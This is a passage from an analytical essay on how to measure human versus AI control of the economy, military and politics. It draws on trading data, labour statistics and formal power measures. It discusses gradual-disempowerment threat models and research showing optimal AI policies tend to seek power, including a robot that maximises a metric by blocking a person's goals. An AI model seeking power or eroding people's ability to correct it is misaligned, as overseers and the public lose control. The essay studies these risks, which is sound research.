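Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each, a purchase of $500,000. A single order of that size would reveal a large buyer to other traders, who might raise their prices. So the manager hands the order to a program that splits it into 40 lots of 100 shares and 30 lots of 200, and sends them out over the morning.

The sellers are mostly automated too. They are market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell the same share and earn the small difference between the two prices. Each time a market maker sells a lot, its system withdraws its old offer to buy and posts a new pair of prices. For each of the 70 lots, the market maker sends three messages and the manager's program sends one, for a total of 280. Other market makers will probably adjust their prices too. In a count of actions, people would account for 1 out of 281,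 or 0.4%, even though a person decided what to buy, how much, and with whose money.

The order is adapted from a similar one in *The Share of Bots to Humans is Rarely a Meaningful Metric*, a post by the finance writer Byrne Hobart in the newsletter Capital Gains, but the message counts here are invented. Hobart argues that the automated activity only connects human decisions to one another. The manager chose the shares, engineers wrote the trading systems, and traders supervise them and adjust their settings. Online advertising is similar. One person opening a news page can set off automatic decisions in up to a dozen systems, but if an advertisement for cheap flights appears beside a report of a plane crash, the airline can call a person about it.

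The argument is stronger for the buyer than for the market makers. Nobody at those firms decided to sell these shares this morning. Their staff set limits, and their software chose the prices. If a sale is attributed to whoever chose to make it, these sales are not human-directed, but a different rule of attribution could give a different answer. Each of the software's choices involves only a few cents per share, though together they help set the price that everyone else pays.

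### Why the ratio rises

Hobart breaks the ratio of bot actions to human actions into at least three variables: the fraction of people who use automation, the fraction of their tasks they hand over, and how thorough the tools are. The first two are at least loosely related to human direction, because they measure how much people delegate. The third mostly reflects how the software works.

Suppose 1,000 people each look up ten things a week. Half of them give two of their ten tasks to an AI agent, so agents handle 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks. A person opens one page per task and an agent opens nine, so people and agents make 9,000 requests each. The next version of the agent checks more sources and opens 90 pages per task. Suppose people still ask the same questions, get the same answers and make the same decisions. The ratio of agent to human requests has risen from 1 to 10, with no change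 in what people direct.

The last row of the table reaches the same ratio in another way, with the original agent and a large increase in delegation.

| | Tasks given to agents | Pages per agent task | Bot requests | Human requests | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| More thorough agents | 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| More delegation | 5,260 | 9 | 47,340 | 4,740 | 91% |

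Someone who saw only the bot share could not tell whether people had handed over a tenth of their tasks or more than half. If agents became more efficient while people delegated more, the population could move from the second row to the third, with delegation rising more than fivefold and the bot share staying at 91%.

Hobart expects ratios like this to keep rising, because people do more of a task when automation makes it cheaper. That seems right, and it means that a rising count would be unsurprising whether people keep or lose control. However, the breakdown doesn't fit all web traffic. A crawler collecting training data adds to the ratio without entering the first two variables, because no user handed it the task.

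### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, machines carried out human decisions and produced a result that humans had not decided on, contrary to what Hobart assumes. Investors in American markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010). Bart Chilton was a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), one of the two agencies that investigated what followed.

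One firm set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to protect against a fall in the value of shares it held. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an algorithm rather than selling them as a single block, passing the job to a broker or managing it personally. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

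The rule speeds up selling whenever volume rises, whether or not there are more buyers. In a calm market, high volume usually means that plenty of people are willing to buy, so a seller can go faster without pushing the price down. But volume can also rise because frightened traders are passing contracts to one another. If 40,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the rule calls for selling 3,600 in the next. If panic triples the volume, it calls for selling 10,800, when buyers are hardest to find. A person selling by hand would probably have noticed the price falling and stopped.

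Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the selling to other markets within minutes. Many participants withdrew, and some securities traded at what Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* calls "absurd" prices. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index of large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss and closing down 348 points.

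The seller wanted to hedge, and the firms that withdrew wanted to protect themselves. Each could point to a human decision behind its own trades, but nobody had decided the market should fall by a thousand points. In the formula for the human share, the fall counts toward *U*, the part that no one directs. Counting algorithmic trades would have shown that trading was heavy that afternoon, but not that nobody had directed the fall.

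It is less clear how much the algorithms contributed to the crash. Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", and people panicked and sold before computers existed. The other agency that investigated the crash was the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. A single system can also produce an unwanted result. Bouveret and colleagues recount that in August 2012, one malfunctioning algorithm lost the trading firm Knight Capital $420 million.

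### Weighting by stakes and discretion

An activity count would be more informative if it weighted each action by what was at stake. In the European share data, specialist firms accounted for 58% of orders but only 24% of value. The difference is probably much larger on the web. Osmonbekov reports an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that people could plausibly hand roughly $20 trillion of work to AI agents, and that only about 1% of it went through agents in the same year as Cloudflare's 57.5% figure.

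Weighting by stakes alone would overstate the control of a machine that handles a lot of money without deciding anything about it. A second weight would reflect discretion, meaning how much of the outcome depends on the machine's choices. Suppose the program's choices about timing can change the cost of the fund manager's $500,000 purchase by at most 0.2%. The program then directs at most $1,000, however many messages it sends. Now suppose a client tells an AI to invest $500,000 as it sees fit, and the AI picks one stock and buys it in a single order. That AI directs nearly all of the money, about 500 times as much as the program, with one order instead of 70.

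Discretion is hard to observe, and it could grow without changing the headline figures. ASIC notes that traditional trading algorithms follow preset instructions, while AI-based ones adapt their strategies as they go. If firms replaced every traditional algorithm with an AI-based one, the algorithmic share of Australian share trading would still be 85%.

Even a count with both weights would have missed the flash crash, because the selling algorithm had almost no discretion. Its owner had fixed the selling rate and programmed it to ignore the price. Detecting such cases requires a separate measure of results that nobody chose. For individual shares, SEC economists have used large price moves that quickly reverse. A study listed in the SEC's *Research and Analysis* found that these happened less often under a system of price limits and trading pauses than in an earlier period with no market-wide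 limits or circuit breakers for individual shares. The evidence of improvement over the simpler circuit breakers used in between was weaker and depended on the method. The rules seem to have given people back some control over the market without requiring algorithms to do less of the trading.

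## Indicators of human influence

A better measurable stand-in for the share of control would track something people need in order to get their way. Money is an obvious candidate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the modern economy as mostly people producing goods and services for other people. As support, it notes that in the United States workers receive about 60% of gross domestic product and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The paper also proposes measures of AI's part in business, culture and government.

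### Labour's share of income

The labour share is what workers earn in pay and benefits, divided by the value of output. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed at around 60% for over a century. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

The 60% figure covers the whole economy, while the Bureau's series covers nonfarm businesses and leaves out government, where most of the measured output is employees' pay. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a third measure, from the Commerce Department, which divides employees' pay and benefits by all income earned in the country. On that measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. But employees' pay excludes what the self-employed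 earn, so the ratio falls when a plumber leaves a firm and makes the same money working alone.

Much of the ten-point gap between the 60% and 49.6% figures could come from the change of definition, so a comparison within one series is safer. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the Bureau's figure for early 2000 as 63.9%, about 11 points above the latest one. For much of the time since then, AI could do very little office work, so at least part of the decline must have other causes.

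The labour share equals pay per hour divided by output per hour, so it can fall even when pay rises faster than inflation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation and output per hour rose 2.4%. Dividing 1.007 by 1.024 gives about 0.983, a fall of 1.7%. The official series, in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), shows the share falling by 1.6% of its value, or a little under one percentage point. A small gap is to be expected because the Bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices, which don't move exactly in line with the prices businesses charge.

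If the labour share kept falling, most households would lose their main source of money, and workers would lose much of their leverage from being able to strike or quit. But the labour share doesn't show who receives the rest. Suppose a bakery has $100,000 a month left after paying for ingredients and rent, and $60,000 goes to its staff and $40,000 to its owner. The owner installs better ovens and cuts the wage bill to $50,000. The labour share drops from 60% to 50%, but people still direct all the money. Now suppose the owner instead keeps every worker on the same pay and lets an AI decide the recipes, prices and shifts. The labour share stays at 60%, but the people in the bakery decide much less than they used to.

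The labour share may also give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks and collapse quite late, but before it takes over the last ones.

Partly for these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure an AI share of GDP, separate from both labour and capital. Existing accounts would count an AI system's earnings as capital income, like the rent from an office block. An AI share would separate the two, but it would need its own rule for attributing income. If a lawyer and an AI draft a contract together for a $5,000 fee, someone has to decide how much of the fee the AI earned.

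### Household consumption

Consumer spending as a fraction of GDP comes closer to measuring direction, since producers have to make what households will buy. Using data retrieved in 2024, Kulveit and colleagues describe the American figure as fairly stable at around 70%. A large fall could mean that the economy had begun to serve something other than people's wants. In their extreme case, nearly all economic activity goes into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that have no value to humans. GDP might be growing quickly, but the ratio would be close to zero.

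The ratio of household consumption to GDP also falls when investment rises and household spending stays the same. Suppose GDP is 100 and households spend 70. If companies then build data centres worth an extra 10 and households buy what they did before, consumption drops from 70% to 64% of GDP. The ratio would also fall if a government took over private hospitals and stopped charging patients, because that spending would move from households to the government, though the same patients may be seeing the same doctors.

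Control can also shift while the ratio stays the same. In the household with a weekly budget of $100, an AI agent chose $60 of the purchases. National accounts would record $100 of household consumption no matter how much of it the agent chose.

Redistribution makes the ratio of household consumption to GDP a less reliable indicator of human influence. Suppose wages shrink to 20% of national income, and the government taxes AI companies and pays households enough to keep their spending at 70% of GDP. People could still buy what they like, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would hold economic leverage over its citizens while no longer relying on their work for its revenue. If it cut the payments, households would have little to bargain with. The consumption ratio would reflect their weak position only after the cut.

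Reading the labour share and the consumption share together would reveal the change earlier, because if consumption holds steady while the labour share falls, households are paying for their purchases with money other than wages. Adding or averaging the two ratios would make less sense, because much of the money counted as wages in the labour share is counted again in the consumption share when workers spend it.

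### Delegation to AI

Another approach is to measure how much work people delegate to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses how people use Claude, distinguishes augmentation, where the user and the AI work through a task together, from automation, where the user hands the task over. Measures of agent autonomy include how long an AI works without human input and how often users let it act without asking first. A rise in automation or in either autonomy measure suggests that people are making fewer of the choices involved in a task. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues thought that people had delegated only a small share of economic decisions to algorithms, mainly in product recommendation, trading and logistics.

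The measured share of work delegated to AI depends heavily on the unit. Suppose people work through 90 tasks with an AI, at five minutes each, and delegate 10 tasks that each take it ten hours. The delegated tasks are 10% of all tasks but 93% of the working time, and both figures are accurate.

The time an AI agent works alone can also be a misleading measure of human control. Suppose one programmer types a single sentence and leaves an AI to work for three hours. Another spends a week writing a detailed specification, with tests the finished program must pass, before leaving the AI to work for the same time. Both runs look equally autonomous by this measure, although the second programmer has decided nearly everything that matters. If a faster model later does each job in 30 minutes, measured autonomy falls by five-sixths, even though each programmer decides as much as before.

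Two of the economic measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose come closer to the share of control: the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers could compare unsupervised spending with total spending, since both are in dollars. They would still have to decide what counts as supervision, which is difficult when, for example, the owner of 4,000 restaurants reads only a monthly summary written by the AI that did the spending.

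### AI in public decisions

For government, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. These are proposals for research, and they give no figures for them.

Counting the decisions AI makes would have the same weakness as counting trades. Suppose a housing office handles 10,000 claims a year. AI software settles 9,500 of them by checking each applicant's income against a limit set by parliament, and officials use their judgement on the 500 that involve unusual hardship. AI's share of the decisions is 95%, but parliament can change the result of all 9,500 by moving the limit. If the office then gives the hardship cases to an AI as well, AI's share rises by only five percentage points, even though those cases contained most of the discretion.

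Counts of decisions made by humans also don't measure the influence of AI advice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians nominally decide but ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A count of votes in parliament would still record every vote as human.

The complexity of legislation has been proposed as a rough guide to whether people can understand the rules they live under. Legislators were writing thousand-page laws long before they had AI, so a rise in complexity may have nothing to do with AI. And an AI that accurately explained a long tax law could help citizens use it without making the law any shorter.

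The last of these proposals, on democratic mechanisms, is the most promising because it would measure human influence directly. Suppose a government adopts 60% of the policy changes that most voters favour and 20% of those that most voters oppose. Ten years later it adopts 45% of the first group and 40% of the second. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 5, so public opinion now seems to make much less difference. This would count as a decline whether the influence had passed to AI systems, to a few rich people or to nobody. The measure would miss a case in which AI systems had shaped what voters wanted.

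### What adoption figures leave out

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects measures of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with news about AI in government, business and society, and presents them as possible signs of gradual disempowerment. It therefore mainly records what AI systems are gaining, which is *A* in the formula for the share of control. These indicators might not change if *U* increased, as when officials no longer dare to change the tax software.

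In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raises the more basic objection that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many people would welcome the help. The same adoption figure could include a nurse who has never programmed but uses AI to build the rota her ward needs, and a bank's engineers who use it until none of them can explain how the bank's payment system works.

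Krueger proposes supplementing such figures with other evidence. Interviews with people who use AI in a particular job or industry could show whether it lets them do more of what they want. Researchers could also ask people whether they feel disempowered, but Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations received above-average approval, which suggests that people may not notice when they are being disempowered.

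Krueger also suggests testing how well people can predict the important features of what a system will do. An artist has power over a picture if they can realise a particular vision. Krueger thinks prompting current AI systems is more like curation, where the artist picks from whatever the system produces. A commenter on the post adds that someone could in theory produce any sound by programming its waveform directly, but a piano gives most composers much more power because it is so easy to work with.

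However, people can predict an outcome without having any control over it. A prisoner may know to the minute when the cell door will open and have no say in it. A test of prediction would therefore also need to include a question about whether people can change what they foresee.

Krueger also recommends sending overseers cases they ought to flag, to test whether they do. Another commenter warns that such tests mostly cover failures that are easy to anticipate. The tests can also miss institutional problems. An inspector may spot a fault but say nothing for fear of legal liability, or the organisation may respond too slowly for the warning to help.

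### Three measures of what someone could do

All these indicators describe what people earn, buy, use or say. Krueger suggests that formal measures of what people could do may help too. The oldest of the three discussed here is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors pick up later. More recent work often looks at the later state of the world instead:

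Empowerment = max I(*X*; *Y*)

Empowerment is the maximum of I(*X*; *Y*) over all possible ways of choosing actions, where *X* is the action, *Y* is the later state, and I(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits of information that the action carries about that state. If four buttons each have a different and certain result, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four do the same thing, it is zero. If two buttons each give the other's result 10% of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

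Nothing in that formula refers to what anyone wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, brought goals in. Their measure, POWER, is the average value that an agent could achieve over many possible goals if it pursued each one as well as possible. For a situation *x*,

POWER(*x*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)]

A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state of the world. *V*\*(*x*) is the total reward from following the best plan from *x* onward, with each step counting for a fraction γ of the step before. The formula subtracts *R*(*x*), the reward for being in *x*, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state that offers a choice between two lasting outcomes has a POWER of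 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random draws.

Turner and colleagues used POWER to study why AI systems might seek power. They proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. A situation's POWER depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to be switched off, being switched off has the highest possible POWER.

The third measure concerns people specifically. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, in effect count the goals that a person can attain:

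*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

*V*(*g*) is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they tend to make and how everyone else, including the AI, behaves. The sum runs over all the goals they might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power.

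In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) later derived much of this formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding a goal that a person has no chance of reaching should not change their power, and a person's powers in two unconnected situations should add up. They chose this approach because they think empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals.

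### Buttons without labels

A drinks machine shows how the three measures differ. It offers tea, coffee, juice or water, and the customer may press one button once. For POWER, each drink's value is a random number between 0 and 1. For human power, each drink is a possible goal and ζ is 2.

| Machine | Empowerment | POWER | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One button, always tea | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
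| Two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Two buttons, one giving tea or coffee at random, the other juice or water | 1 bit | 0.62 | 0 bits |
| Four labelled buttons, one for each drink | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Four unlabelled buttons, one for each drink | 2 bits | 0.80 | −2 bits |

In the third row, the customer can get any of the four drinks, but only with probability 1/2. The sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and log₂ 1 is zero. Empowerment does not reflect the loss of reliability, because the choice of button still carries one bit of information about which drink arrives.

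The last row is a small version of a case Krueger describes, in which an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe without telling them what the buttons do. That person could change almost anything but has very little power to get what they want. On the drinks machine, a customer who has to guess gets the right drink a quarter of the time, so the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 and human power is −2 bits. The other two measures are the same for this machine and the labelled one, because empowerment depends only on the machine, and POWER in its standard form assumes that the user already knows the best plan. With more presses, the customer could learn what each button does, but experimenting with the remote control would be risky because some buttons might do permanent damage.

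Adding options can reduce a person's power even when the options are labelled. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when they have more options. In a simple version of their model, a customer who wants one of *k* drinks presses the right button with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 3, a machine with 5 drinks gives the customer 1.8 bits of power, and one with 19 drinks gives 2.4 bits. A machine with 100 drinks gives only 1.5 bits, because the customer gets the right drink just 17% of the time, yet its empowerment is the highest of the three, at 6.6 bits. An AI agent that offered its owner hundreds of settings could score very well on empowerment in the same way.

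*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either help the person reach any of the goals, or block the goals and let the person flip seven switches that affect nothing they care about. With the switches, the person can flip one or do nothing at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the robot's help, there are only 13 histories (reaching one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaching none), or about 3.7 bits. A robot built to maximise empowerment would therefore block the goals and offer the switches.

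Another example is a scrambled interface. A person has two possible goals and normally attains the one they pursue 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces the other. As long as the person doesn't notice and adjust, they never get what they want. The outcome still depends on their goal as strongly as before, and an observer who knew about the swap could infer the goal from it just as well. The counterfactual rule of attribution would therefore give the scrambled interface the same score as the working one, which is a weakness of the rule.

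Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose an indicator that a company could calculate from records of how people use its AI. It compares *p*, the rate at which users attain the goal they are pursuing, with *q*, the rate at which they would attain it by chance:

*p* log₂(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

Comparing users' success rate with the rate expected by chance gives a minimum for how much outcomes reveal about users' goals. If the chance rate is 10%, this minimum is about 2.0 bits when users succeed 80% of the time and about 0.45 bits when they succeed 40% of the time. It reaches zero at 10% and then rises again, to 0.15 bits for users who never succeed, because making users fail every time also requires information about what they want. Anyone using the indicator would therefore have to check that success was above chance. They would also need to know what each user was trying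 to do, which company records may not show.

Calculating human power for a whole society would be much harder because it requires a model of what can happen, what people might want and how they would act. Heitzig and Potham tested their measure on a small grid with one simulated person, one robot and a locked door. The robot's only objective was to increase the person's power, and it had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging evidence that the measure captures something useful, although the test was far simpler than an economy.

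### Why power does not add up to 100%

None of the formal measures can replace *H* in the formula for the share of control, because the amounts of power they measure do not add up to a fixed total. Suppose two people share a flat, and either can set the heating to any temperature. Each has complete power over it as long as the other leaves it alone, so their power would add up to 200%. If they start changing it back and forth, both lose power and nobody gains it.

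AI systems and people can also gain power together. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the AI can understand and use. Suppose the person's power rises from 2 bits to 3, and the AI's from 2 to 6. The person can now attain 8 goals instead of 4, but their share of the combined bits has fallen from 50% to 33%. The AI can now attain 64 goals, so if we add up goals instead of bits, the person's share has fallen from 50% to 11%. Neither percentage is a share of control, since the person and the AI may be able to attain many of the same goals.

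It is safer to follow each person's power over time. If a person loses one bit of power, the effective number of goals they can attain has halved, whatever has happened to anyone else.

Adding up people's bits would hide how unequally they hold power, just as the share of control does. Heitzig and Potham instead give each person with *W* bits a score of −2^(−*W*) and add the scores. Two people with one bit each, enough for a single yes-or-no choice, have a total score of −1. If one of them loses that choice, their score falls from −1/2 to −1. The other's score can rise towards zero but never reach it, so the total stays below −1 however powerful the other person becomes.

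## Combining economic, military and political control in one number

Suppose people direct 60% of a country's economy, 10% of its armed forces and 90% of its political decisions. These shares can be averaged to estimate overall human control because, unlike dollars and votes, they have no units. But a simple average treats a tenth of the armed forces as equal to a tenth of political decisions, and nothing in the shares justifies that weighting. Political scientists have had the same difficulty in scoring the power of states, though they can at least check their scores against two centuries of wars and disputes.

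### Scores for the power of states

The most widely used score is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It comes with Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set on states from 1816 to 2022, and has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each component, researchers divide the state's amount by the total for all states. They then average the results:

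CINC = (sum of the state's six shares) / 6

This removes the units, but giving every component the same weight is still a choice. It can give the same score to two states that few generals would consider equally dangerous. A poor state with 20% of the world's people and city-dwellers and 2% of each other component scores 0.08, as does a heavily armed industrial state with 4% of the people and city-dwellers and 10% of each other component.

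A total can also hide mistakes. An early version of the data gave Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15,200 instead of 1,004. Correcting that entry, one of about 72,000, cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. The error was easier to spot in the personnel figure, which was fifteen times too large, than in the score, which only made Russia look surprisingly strong.

Scholars designed scores like CINC to explain how major powers balance against one another over long periods. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, judges their record mixed even for that purpose. For a single dispute, the standard measure is the capability ratio, which is one side's CINC score divided by the combined score of both sides, the same form as *H* / (*H* + *A*). Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio predicted how militarised disputes ended barely better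 than random guessing.

Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to combine the same underlying data differently, and their score predicted outcomes about ten times better. Because the earlier score had improved predictions only slightly, the new one may still leave many outcomes unexplained. But the result suggests that much of the earlier score's weakness came from how scholars had combined its components. Nobody could do the same for the human share of control, because the method needs many past cases with known outcomes, and there is no set of past societies in which some lost control to AI and others kept it.

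Some factors that decide wars are missing from the data. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, cites military doctrine, readiness and the ability to project force over a distance as reasons why comparisons of CINC or GDP predict specific conflicts poorly.

In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley objects to gross totals for a different reason, which is that they count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities. As a simple stand-in for net resources, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person. In tests on great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years, net measures predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross ones. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, describes a related measure, surplus domestic product, as GDP minus the cost of keeping the population at bare subsistence. The table applies all three measures to two invented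 countries, with subsistence at $800 per person.

| | Large, poor country | Small, rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 50 million |
| GDP per person | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| GDP | $1 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| Surplus domestic product | $0.2 trillion | $0.76 trillion |
| GDP × GDP per person (poor country = 1) | 1 | 12.8 |

The poor country is ahead on GDP, but the rich one is almost four times as strong on surplus and almost thirteen times as strong on Beckley's formula. The formula magnifies both differences and errors because it uses GDP twice. In 2014 Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% overnight when statisticians revised how they calculated it. Kitchen notes that many power formulas would imply that Nigeria had nearly doubled its power. By Beckley's formula, it would have become 3.6 times as powerful.

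The human share of resources relative to AI also depends on whether the measure is gross or net. Suppose people direct 60 units of an economy's resources and need 40 of them for food, housing and medicine, while AI systems direct the other 40 and need 10 to keep running. People then direct 60% of all resources but only 40% of the resources left for gaining influence.

### What each average assumes

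The shares 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 have an arithmetic mean of 0.53. Their geometric mean, the cube root of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, is 0.38, and their minimum is 0.1. These results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

| Situation | Economy | Military | Politics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
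| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Same total, spread more evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| People regain much of the economy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| People lose the rest of the military | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who uses the arithmetic mean assumes that a point gained in one domain makes up for a point lost in any other. If people lost their last 10% of control over the armed forces but raised their political share from 90% to 100%, the mean would stay at 0.53, even though they would have no military control left.

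The geometric mean depends on proportional changes in each share rather than changes in percentage points, so halving one share cancels out doubling another. If people's military share halved from 10% to 5%, even complete control of the economy and politics would not make up for it, because the product of the three shares would be 1 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which is less than the original 0.054.

With the minimum, a high share in one domain can't make up for a low share in another. This makes sense if whoever controls the domain where humans have the least control can undo human decisions in the others, as an AI-run army might by ignoring property law and closing parliament. But if parliament could order the army to disband and the army would obey, political control might be enough to recover everything else, and the maximum, 0.9, would be a better summary than the minimum. The right rule depends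 on which domains can override the others, and the three shares don't contain that information.

The results also depend on how researchers divide control into domains. If they counted the army, navy and air force as separate domains with a human share of 0.1 each, the arithmetic mean would drop from 0.53 to 0.36 and the geometric mean from 0.38 to 0.22. The minimum would not change, but adding one narrow domain in which humans direct 2% of activity would lower it to 0.02, however little that domain mattered.

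### One figure or several

A single figure can show whether human control is higher or lower than it was ten years ago. With separate figures, a government could point to politics while its critics pointed to the economy, and both would be right. A single figure also makes forecasting easier. International Futures, a computer model of long-term global change, requires estimates of states' power to project how they will treat each other. The Pardee Center's *IP Equations* therefore includes a power calculation, though it acknowledges much debate about which components to use and how to combine them.

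Another argument for using one figure is that money can be converted into other kinds of power. A rich state can buy ships, and a rich company can pay lobbyists. Beckley's results partly support this, since the formula includes no measure of soldiers or weapons. If money converted perfectly, only the economic share would be worth tracking.

How easily people can convert one kind of control into another depends on institutions. Tellis argues in *Assessing National Power in Asia* that a state's performance, including its relations with society and its ability to act rationally, determines how well it can turn material resources into power. A government that owns factories can usually order them to make tanks, but people who own shares in a company run by AI systems may find it much harder to turn their dividends into control of an army run by other AI systems.

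Kitchen argues that there is no common standard for comparing different kinds of power, so anyone who combines them into a single score must choose the weights more or less arbitrarily. These weights can differ enormously. Beckley proposes GDP times GDP per person as a measure of national power by itself, while the Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) gives a forecast of the same quantity a weight of 0.83% in a larger index.

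The weights given to the three domains can determine whether human control seems to rise or fall. Suppose a treaty on autonomous weapons raises the human share of military control from 0.1 to 0.3, while the economic share falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the political share stays at 0.9. With equal weights, the combined share doesn't change. If the economy counts for half and the other domains for a quarter each, the combined share falls from 0.55 to 0.50. If the military counts for half instead, it rises from about 0.43 to 0.48.

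Kitchen allows that a single score could work if kinds of power converted easily, or if all power served one purpose. People who study disempowerment might reply that they have one purpose in mind, keeping the ability to correct AI systems when they go wrong. Each domain's weight would then be its contribution to that ability. But the contributions would change with the situation. A court order might be enough to stop an AI that runs a shopping service, while stopping one that controls missiles might require military force.

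Combining figures within a domain is sometimes easier. Kitchen finds that it works best for economic, financial and technological questions, where most things have a price. Even so, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can capture the growth of an economy of humans, AI agents and robots, because investment, adoption by firms, robot installations and data centres' electricity use are different kinds of statistics. For example, there is no obvious way to add the $252.3 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024 to a count of robots.

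The most serious problem with averaging is that force can override legal ownership. People may legally own 60% of an economy, but their ownership is worth little if an army stops enforcing it. This is a reason to report the military share separately, but not to treat it as decisive. Kitchen argues that superior military power does not settle every conflict, and notes that the United States failed to achieve its goals against North Vietnam, although few people would say it was the less powerful of the two. Using the lowest of the three shares could therefore be as misleading as averaging them.

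A proposal for measuring control over culture combines both approaches. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, defines a Cultural Human Influence Index as a weighted sum of four parts:

- Production: the proportion of widely consumed works that humans mainly create, weighted by how much attention they get.
- Selection: the proportion of decisions about distributing and curating culture that humans make.
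- Participation: how much people interact with other people, as opposed to AI systems, and how deeply.
- Diversity: how varied AI-generated and AI-curated culture is, compared with what humans in the same place produce.

Citizens' assemblies would help set the weights. A large enough fall in any one part within 12 months would trigger a regulatory review, whatever happened to the total, and diversity would also have a minimum. A government could then publish one figure without a gain in one part hiding a collapse in another. However, countries with different weights could not compare their totals. And if AI systems began producing more varied songs, the diversity score could rise, and the index of human influence with it, even though no person had gained influence.

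Kitchen also warns that officials may start trying to improve a score instead of what it represents, as someone with a fitness tracker may come to care more about steps than health. A government judged by the average human share of control could raise that average by keeping people in charge of parking permits while handing missile defences to an AI.

### How a loss in one domain spreads

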